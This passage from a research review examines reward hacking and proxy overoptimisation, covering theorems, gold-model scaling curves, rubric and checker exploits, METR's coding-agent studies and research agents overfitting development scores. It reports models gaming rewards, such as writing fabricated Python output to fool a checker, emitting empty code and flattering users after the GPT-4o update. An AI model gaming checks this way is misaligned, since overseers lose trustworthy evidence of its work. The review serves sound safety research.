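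The theorem also depends on the proxy staying fixed. If the optimiser had to keep the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy would be a real gain. But designers would need to know which attributes to protect, and they may have left them out because they didn't know. People could instead revise the proxy regularly to include whatever matters most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this also guarantees improvement, as long as the optimiser doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions.

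### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests are an incomplete proxy for good software. They check whether code behaves correctly in chosen cases, but usually not whether other programmers can read, document and extend it. AI developers use tests heavily to train and compare coding models.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an early measurement of what this leaves out. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR then ran tests that the projects' developers had written and the agent had never seen. The agent passed them 38% of the time.

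METR staff reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one still had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on these tasks.

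In a larger follow-up study, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written ones without knowing which were which. The AI patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The projects had already accepted all the human-written patches, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them, so METR scaled the AI results to allow for this strictness. Even then, the acceptance rate for AI patches was about 24 percentage points below their test score. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

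The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. OpenAI has pointed out that tests can also be too strict, because developers often write them for one particular solution. But METR checked 27 issues and found valid patches that had failed the tests for only one of them.

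The METR studies show that tests omit important qualities, but they don't show that agents sacrifice those qualities to pass. In the 2025 study, submissions that failed the tests had documentation and formatting problems about as often as those that passed, although the sample was very small. The agent seems to have neglected these qualities whether or not it got the main function right.

Progress may have stalled between two of the models in the 2026 study. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate was barely higher because maintainers rejected many of the additional patches for poor code quality. The next Claude model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, improved mainly on code quality. Across all five models, METR found only weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores.

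Attempts to optimise other qualities of code have revealed real trade-offs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on improving AI-written code, describes a model that learned to produce empty code or comments when its reward measured code quality alone. In another project, repeated rounds of security improvements produced overengineered code, and training on that code made models less useful. Only 15 of the 124 studies in the review measured any quality besides the one they targeted, so researchers could easily have missed similar trade-offs elsewhere.

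Some problems appear only when someone changes the code later. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) examines pairs of successive changes to the same software. In some cases, human and AI code both passed the tests for the first change, but an agent's second change worked only when it built on the human code. The clearest predictors of this were subtle differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) reports that agents' contributions introduce more security weaknesses than human ones when merged.

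These problems vary with the agent, however. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents in real projects. The agents differed more from one another than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance. Poor quality is therefore avoidable when AI writes code that works.

### Whether any proxy is safe at every level of pressure

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what a proxy would need for a reversal to be impossible. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Formally, there must be no two policies A and B such that

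J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B).

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, provided the robot doesn't choose its actions at random.

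If the robot can choose at random, this proxy becomes hackable too. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1. A policy with a 90% chance of cleaning both the attic and the kitchen, and a 10% chance of cleaning nothing, has an average proxy value of 0.9 and an average true value of 1.8. Cleaning only the attic therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though it is the worse policy.

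Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. When an agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. This is because, unless the proxy and the true reward point in the same direction, some direction raises one and lowers the other, and the agent can shift a policy inside the polytope that way. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies that don't all behave identically, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

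The definition covers anything that could go wrong, however unlikely. The proxy 4x + y is hackable, since adding 1 to x and subtracting 2 from y raises it by 2 while lowering V by 1. But steepest ascent from zero never takes that step, and V rises throughout. Almost every proxy in the simulations by Karwowski and colleagues must have been hackable, yet about four in five experiments showed no reversal. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. They also limit their results to worlds with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

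*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of hacking closer to practical concerns. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it achieves less true reward than the base policy. In the two-variable example, with (0, 0) as the base, the fall in V from 24 to 20 would not count as hacking, because V would still be well above zero.

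*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain to remain safe when an extremely capable agent optimises it. The proxy is fixed and scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. To keep the agent's expected performance above a chosen safety threshold, the proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over possible environments. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events, one with probability equal to the safety threshold and the other with probability close to the average true reward from optimising an arbitrary objective.

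If those two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is a modest amount of data. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be astronomically larger, because they think good outcomes are far rarer than this among everything a very capable agent could bring about. Their conclusion therefore depends on how rare good outcomes are, which nobody has measured. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one outcome is good gives no information about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but the groups must still be independent of each other.

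They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call *Goldilocks' law*. It compares the agent with the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. As long as a proxy may carry some information, however little, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will do better than that uninformed policy. The proof uses a KL penalty to keep the agent close to a random choice among the best uninformed policies. A slight push towards policies in that group with higher proxy scores improves the average result if the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated within the group.

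Goldilocks' law assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that there is some chance the best uninformed policies differ in how well they actually perform. It doesn't cover every proxy, and it gives no method for finding the right level of pressure and no minimum size for the gain.

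## Measured curves when language models are optimised against a learned reward

Plotting the true objective against optimisation pressure requires measuring that objective many times. When the objective is human approval, each measurement takes a person's time. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI avoided this by using a model in place of people. Most later measurements have followed the method in their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

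### The gold-model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human judgements, as the truth. They used this *gold* reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs to serve as proxies. They optimised a language model against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model, using the gold score as the held-out evaluation.

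Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The curves for single prompts were less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers it picked one about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it picked one about a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

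### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they calculated the divergence directly from the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and found that these formulas fitted the gold score R well:

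- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In best-of-n, α is the initial gain per unit of distance and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks. The coefficients depend on the reward model and on the method, so α values from the two formulas can't be compared.

The score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and the score there is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the value of d at the peak.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the score there is βd.

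If α = 1 and β = 0.2 in best-of-n, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach.

| Samples | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these coefficients, the curve is very flat around the peak, so sampling too much mostly wastes computing power. Going from 100 samples to 1,400 raises the gold score by only 0.07, and going from 1,400 to 60,000 lowers it by only 0.09. If the formula continued to hold, the score would return to zero at d = 5, after roughly 200 billion samples.

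In reinforcement learning, the peak's location depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 20 to about 106. The same change in the best-of-n formula moves it from 1.6 to 2.8. A safe stopping point for one reward model may therefore be a poor guide for another, even if the two look similar.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then ran the experiment up to 60,000, and the new results agreed with the formula. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the starting policy. The alternatives the researchers tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

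### What moved the peak

Larger reward models gave higher and later peaks. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every reward model and only β fell as size increased. Gao and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that larger reward models score unfamiliar answers more reliably. They attributed most of the β term to the extremal variant, in which optimisation moves the policy outside the range of answers the proxy was trained on.

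More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. But the coefficients didn't change with the amount of data in a clean pattern.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing pattern. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers and carries no information about any others. However hard someone optimises, they can't expect to do better than picking the best of those 2M. A limit of K on the KL divergence imposes a second ceiling. Together these give

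gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. With σ = 1 and p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9, and a million allow 5.4. The KL divergence worth spending rises only from 7.6 to 14.5. Developers who collect a thousand times as much data can therefore push about twice as far, measured by KL divergence.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. But it describes the best gain the data can support, so it doesn't predict how far the true reward will fall if someone keeps optimising a particular proxy.

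Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. With only two sizes compared, this is weak evidence that the peak and the gap are generally unaffected by policy size.

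Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy without raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to go through the same rise and fall in gold score. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models, Lambert puts the difference at about tenfold. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

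### Curves without a peak

Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward peak and then fall. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect the ranking, so drawing more samples can't systematically make the result worse. A large gap between proxy and gold scores therefore isn't evidence of a turning point unless the gap grows as optimisation continues.

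In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) worked out which shapes the true-reward curve can take under best-of-n. They rank all possible answers by proxy score, from u = 0 (lowest) to u = 1 (highest). A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking. For the best of n answers, u has probability density nu^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The shape of the curve depends on how the true reward changes along the ranking.

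| True reward from the bottom of the proxy ranking to the top | Effect of more samples |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Steady improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Improvement, then decline ("reward hacking") |
| Falls, then rises | Decline, then improvement ("reward grokking") |
| Falls throughout | Decline from the start |

If the true reward starts to fall at a low point in the ranking, the peak may come before n = 2, in which case any selection lowers the true reward.

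Khalaf and colleagues claim that for any bounded true reward the curve has at most one turning point. This fails when the true reward changes direction more than once along the proxy's ranking. Suppose answers are worth 1 if they lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles of that ranking or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of the highest-ranked of n samples is then 0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n. It rises from 0.40 with one sample to 0.61 with three, falls to 0.05 at about 45, and climbs back to 0.63 at 1,000. Someone who tested only up to 45 samples would wrongly conclude that the proxy was useless under strong optimisation.

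This rise and fall is nevertheless common in practice. Khalaf and colleagues found it when they repeated the gold-model experiment with different models, using 12,600 answers to each prompt and proxies with 44 million parameters. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

### Newer training methods and judges

The original experiment used a separate reward model that produced a single number. Some newer methods have no such model and adjust the policy directly from pairs of better and worse answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports that Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline with these methods in 2024, sometimes before training had gone through the data once.

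Other developers replace the reward model with a language model that compares two answers and picks the better one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested such judges on story writing. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on Reddit stories. The proxy judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the policies had 0.6 to 8 billion. At each step, a policy wrote pairs of new stories, the proxy judge picked the better story in each pair, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like those picked. The researchers then used the gold judge's choices to rate the policies on an Elo scale, as in chess.

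Some proxy judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered at once produced the policy with the higher peak. From peak to the end of the run, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points, compared with 60 for the others. On the usual scale, a 130-point lead means winning about 68% of comparisons. The two kinds of judge also had different training, so reasoning itself may not explain these differences. Still, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to how well it would work as a training signal.

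Policy size mattered more here than in the 2022 experiment, at least with reasoning judges. Policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the roughly 460 training steps, the 4-billion policy around step 320, and the 8-billion policy around step 130. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues measured training steps rather than KL divergence, so the two experiments don't directly contradict each other.

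Weaker regularisation, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, raised the peak gold rating from 357 at the strongest setting to 1,122 at the weakest. The six best combinations of judge and policy all peaked at step 420 or later, so they may not have reached their real turning points before the experiment ended. In these runs, stopping too early would have been a worse mistake than stopping too late.

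### Rubric-based rewards

For open-ended questions, developers now often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question, and have a language model judge which criteria an answer meets. A rubric makes the proxy easier to read, but real quality still peaks and then falls as optimisation continues. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science rubrics with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps they tested the policies on separate benchmarks, scoring them with both the cheap judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which served as the gold standard.

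On the medical benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The cheap judge's score went on rising to 72%. Smaller policies also declined, and the science benchmark showed much larger falls:

| Policy size (parameters) | Medical: peak gold score | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak gold score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
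|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

Larger policies reached higher peak gold scores, but the size of the later fall shows no clear trend with policy size. A strict gold judge could explain low gold scores overall, but Yang and colleagues point out that it couldn't explain why the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, unless its strictness changed with the policy.

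A stronger judge can delay the decline or prevent it for the length of a run. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. On HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint.

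They also asked three frontier models whether the answers really met the criteria that the training judge had newly credited at each checkpoint. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results to the smaller one under the weak judge, with the share starting near 39% and rising by about 25 percentage points.

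A newer judge isn't necessarily strong enough. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter policy with either GPT-4o-mini or the more recent GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. In both cases, training reward rose while scores from a panel of other judges fell. Some answers received credit for information they didn't contain. The wording of the rubric also matters. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), policies trained on first-draft rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, whereas rubrics refined against a variety of excellent answers kept performance up for much longer.

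### Rewards from automatic checks

The decline disappears when a program can check the result exactly. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the best of many computer programs. When a learned judge made the choice, the true score of the chosen programs peaked near 512 samples and then fell to 0.104. When the choice was based on running the programs, the true score was still rising at 2,048 samples, where it reached 0.831.

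In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a policy started with a true score of 0.731 on held-out tasks. After 150 steps of training against an exact checker, its true score averaged 0.871. After 150 steps against a degraded checker, its true score was 0.667, although the checker gave it 0.940.

Checkers used in practice often make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters more than the initial error rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with errors deliberately added to the checker. Random errors at moderate rates slowed training but hardly affected the final result. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

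Checkers that consistently accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. In one version, the checker accepted any answer close to the right number. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the models had almost nothing to learn from and their true performance stalled. In another, it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with that word and mostly still did the arithmetic properly, so performance levelled off below what a perfect checker achieved. When the required word was "python", the models learned to write something resembling Python code and make up its output, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero.

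Egashira and colleagues found that they couldn't use a checker's initial error rate to predict which of these would happen. A complete collapse was possible even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first. The outcome depended on whether the behaviour that triggered the error was easy to learn and whether it interfered with the real task.

The peak thus persists with 2026 methods and policies of up to 32 billion parameters when the judge is weak. These policies are much smaller than the leading commercial models, for which comparable curves are scarce. One commercial failure fits the pattern. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it agree with almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. As Lambert recounts, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards during training. Offline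 benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers felt something was off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for excessive agreement.

### The gold model is also a proxy

A gold-model experiment measures how far a proxy reward model diverges from the gold model, but the gold model can also be wrong. In a riddle about something full of holes, for example, it preferred the answer "pothole" to the usual answer, "sponge". Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their work. Their curves don't include any difference between the gold model's labels and what people want.

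The story-writing experiment has the same weakness. Its gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of human-written pairs, but nobody checked it against people on the trained policies' stories. In one of the successful runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also used a different, much larger model to compare the best policies from the two kinds of judge. It picked the supposedly better ones in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

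Strong judges can miss the same flaws if they use the same rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the model it started from, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A gold score may therefore keep rising after the policy has started to get worse.

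The measured peak comes too late if the gold and proxy models make the same mistakes, because both scores reward those mistakes. It may come too early if the gold model scores unfamiliar answers too low. Using real human data doesn't rule out shared mistakes. Lambert describes an experiment in which Anthropic split its human preference data in half, trained a separate 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, then optimised a policy against one model and scored it with both. This can expose errors that only one model makes, but if the people who supplied the data tended to favour long answers, both models would learn to favour them too.

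## Research agents whose scores rise while held-out results stand still

Research agents optimise whole experiments. They rewrite the training recipe, the data or the program behind a result, rather than adjusting one model's answers. In 2026 several teams ran such agents for hours, days or weeks and also measured the results outside the optimisation loop, so readers can check how much of each gain was real.

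### The loop, step by step

One of the fullest descriptions of such a loop comes from a study of ten ways in which language models misbehave. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them train small language models to stop deceiving users, for example. Each agent repeats these steps:

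1. It reads a survey of earlier research, a leaderboard of every method tried so far, and its own notes on past attempts.
2. It ranks a few ideas and writes up the best one as a short paper, before it has any results.
3. A second AI model reads the code and rejects it if it breaks the rules, for instance by using test data.
4. The agent's program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
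5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on several benchmarks, without showing the agent any test questions.
6. The agent posts the score and the code to a shared forum, then starts again in a fresh session.

Five agents work side by side for up to 48 hours, and a run yields roughly 150 scored methods.

The score affects the outcome twice. During the run, the agents extend whatever scored well. At the end, people keep the method with the highest score, which is best-of-n selection with n at about 150. A loop can therefore go wrong through the agents' choices, the final selection, or both.

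In most of the 2026 studies, the tests outside the optimisation loop were only partly held out, because the agents found out the results or people used them to help pick the winner.

### A development score that stopped guiding the search

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that researchers at Amazon built to handle *post-training*, the later stages of training that turn a general language model into one that does particular tasks well. They applied it to a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, aiming to do well in a public competition on logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to work out a hidden rule and apply it. The puzzles include bit manipulation and algebraic equations.

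The loop calculated a *development score* itself and could look up its score on the competition's public leaderboard. In each round, eight copies of an agent started from the same human-written recipe. One reran that recipe unchanged to show how much results varied by chance, and each of the others explored a different kind of change. Another agent then summarised the results and compared the two scores, and a *meta agent* rewrote the instructions for the next round. The campaign lasted several weeks, with no human involvement between the starting recipe and the final submission.

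| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human-written recipe) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Over the first two rounds, the development score rose by 0.05 and the leaderboard score by 0.04. In round 3, the development score rose by another 0.09, but the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. The agents had been working on the model's most obvious weakness, the equation puzzles, where its score had long been stuck at about 0.65. Some candidates now scored as high as 0.82 on them.

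The loop also ran the opposite test, giving equation puzzles less weight in training. The development score on those puzzles fell, but the leaderboard score did not. Evidently, equation puzzles were no longer limiting the leaderboard score.

The meta agent then told the next agents to look for changes that might lower the development score but raise the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing puzzle types that took up too much of the training data. It also told them to choose between saved versions of the model by a reweighted score, and to distrust any development gain that an outside check didn't confirm. In round 4, the development score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86. That put the model eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, just behind the top score of 0.87.

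Two explanations fit both tests. The development set may give equations more weight than the leaderboard does, or the agents may have overfitted to the particular equations in the development set. Reweighting would fix the first problem, but the second would require new puzzles. The 0.01 improvement in round 4 is weak evidence for the first explanation.

Shi and colleagues present this change of course as a discovery, because the system revised what it counted as evidence. That is only partly fair, since the meta agent's fixed rules already required it to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and the gap between the two scores as a warning. The agent didn't have to work out that a development score can mislead, but it did usefully identify when that had happened and which puzzles were responsible. Without the leaderboard, round 3 would have looked like the best round of the campaign.

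Shi and colleagues stress that this is a single, unreplicated campaign. The last two leaderboard gains are each 0.01, the smallest change a score with two decimal places can show. By round 2, the loop's results had already shown that chance differences between training runs could exceed small development gains. The leaderboard also wasn't strictly held out, because the loop received its leaderboard score after every round.

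The contrast in round 3 is much larger than these uncertainties. It places a stall point somewhere between development scores of 0.84 and 0.93, at least for the kind of change the agents were making then. The development score was still somewhat useful, since round 4 beat round 2 on both measures.

### When the highest score belongs to a bad program

The real result levelled off in Amazon's campaign, but it sometimes fell sharply in a project on DNA. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had agents write programs that find the short DNA pattern a given protein binds to. A good program finds a pattern that separates real binding sites from decoys. The usual measure is the chance that a real site scores higher than a decoy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

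One program from the project, which Smith named DALE, scored 0.842 on data for 132 proteins, compared with 0.803 for the standard tool STREME. To find out which parts of the agents' routine of hypotheses, predictions and reviews had helped, Smith then ran ten versions of the loop ten times each, all with the language model GLM-4.7. The agents optimised their programs against a proxy benchmark of 15 proteins. Smith later scored a selection of the programs on a fuller benchmark of 53 proteins, with decoys from the human genome.

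One run has a clear turning point. An early program scored 0.816 on the full benchmark and one from the middle of the run scored 0.844, but a late one scored only 0.699, while the proxy climbed to 1.019, the highest in any of the ten versions. (The proxy can exceed 1, so it must include something besides the usual measure.) Anyone choosing by the proxy would have kept the late program, the worst of the three. Three programs are too few to tell exactly where the decline began.

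The full-benchmark score did rise in some other runs. The simplest version of the loop gave the agent only the problem, a way to score its work, a starting program and its last attempt. In one stretch of this version's runs, the full-benchmark score rose from 0.859 to 0.874. This version also had by far the best proxy scores, with its runs peaking at 0.891 on average.

For comparison, Smith collected about 200 *one-shot* programs, each written by an agent in a single attempt without feedback. The best of 15 would score about 0.846 on the proxy, well below the simplest loop. The loop's advantage disappeared on the full benchmark, where its best program scored 0.874 and the best one-shot program scored 0.876. The most elaborate version of the loop scored lower than the one-shot programs even on the proxy, at 0.803, and used seven to eight times as much text processing as 15 one-shot attempts.

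Smith also tested three open-source systems that evolve code by mutation and selection. Their programs from the middle of a run did about as well as everything else. Final programs with proxy scores near 1 scored only 0.58 to 0.60 on the full benchmark, or found no pattern in real data. The best program in the study, at 0.882, came from a run whose proxy score never exceeded 0.836. Two repeats of that run reached higher proxy scores, but their programs scored only 0.805 and 0.702 on the full benchmark.

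An agent that keeps returning to the same 15 proteins can gradually fit their quirks, but iteration is not the only cause of the mismatch between proxy and full-benchmark scores, which also appeared among one-shot programs written without seeing any scores. Across most of these programs, the two scores rose together. Above a proxy score of about 0.87 this relationship no longer held, because the program with the highest proxy score in one of the two pools did very badly on the full benchmark.

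That pool held 114 programs. The bad one has the highest proxy score, so it is selected whenever it is in the batch. The chance that a random batch includes it is 13% for 15 programs, 53% for 60, and 100% for all 114. The expected result therefore gets worse as the batch grows. In the other pool, which came from a different prompt, larger batches gave better results that gradually levelled off.

So selection alone can reproduce the failure, which shows that iteration isn't necessary for it. But the result depended on a single program in one pool, so it can't tell us how often selection fails in this way. A milder problem in the same pools is that selection by proxy would have passed over the one-shot program that did best on the full benchmark, because its proxy score of 0.802 was only a little above average.

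Smith concludes more broadly that agents like these sample and recombine what their model learned in training and don't reason beyond it. A study of one model on one task can't establish that, and Smith grants that the design can't separate a loop's progress from lucky draws. The evidence better supports the narrower finding that extra iterations in the best loop reliably raised the proxy score but barely changed the score on the full benchmark.

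### Gains that depend on one model and dataset

A method can also do very well on test data from the task where agents found it but much less well elsewhere. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on *weak-to-strong supervision*, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

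The measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score).

The last score in the formula comes from training the same strong model, the student, on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time. A student that recovers 0.23 of the gap is then right 64.6% of the time, and one that recovers 0.97 is right 79.4% of the time.

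The agents worked on predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student model had 4 billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents never had the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a *validation set*, meaning data for choosing between methods. The 0.97 is therefore partly a proxy score, and transfer to other data is the better evidence.

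Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports what happened when the team applied two of the agents' best methods to judging whether answers to mathematics and coding problems were correct. The team could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, where it still recovered about twice as much as the human-tuned methods. The second method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in code. It relied heavily on the strong model's ability to judge answers without training, which was much weaker for code.

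In a less successful trial at production scale, the team adapted one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and data on which chat answers people find helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise.

The method they tried estimates how likely each of the weak teacher's labels is to be right. It asks the untrained strong model, in several wordings, which of two answers is better and records how strongly it favours each. It combines these preferences with an estimate of when the teacher tends to err, corrects the labels, and trains the student on them. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct much.

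Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they asked it to choose between A and B immediately, without reasoning first. They also suggest, more generally, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure in the particular models and data on which the agents found them. Such a method works elsewhere only if the same structure is present. Both explanations could be true, and one trial can't distinguish between them.

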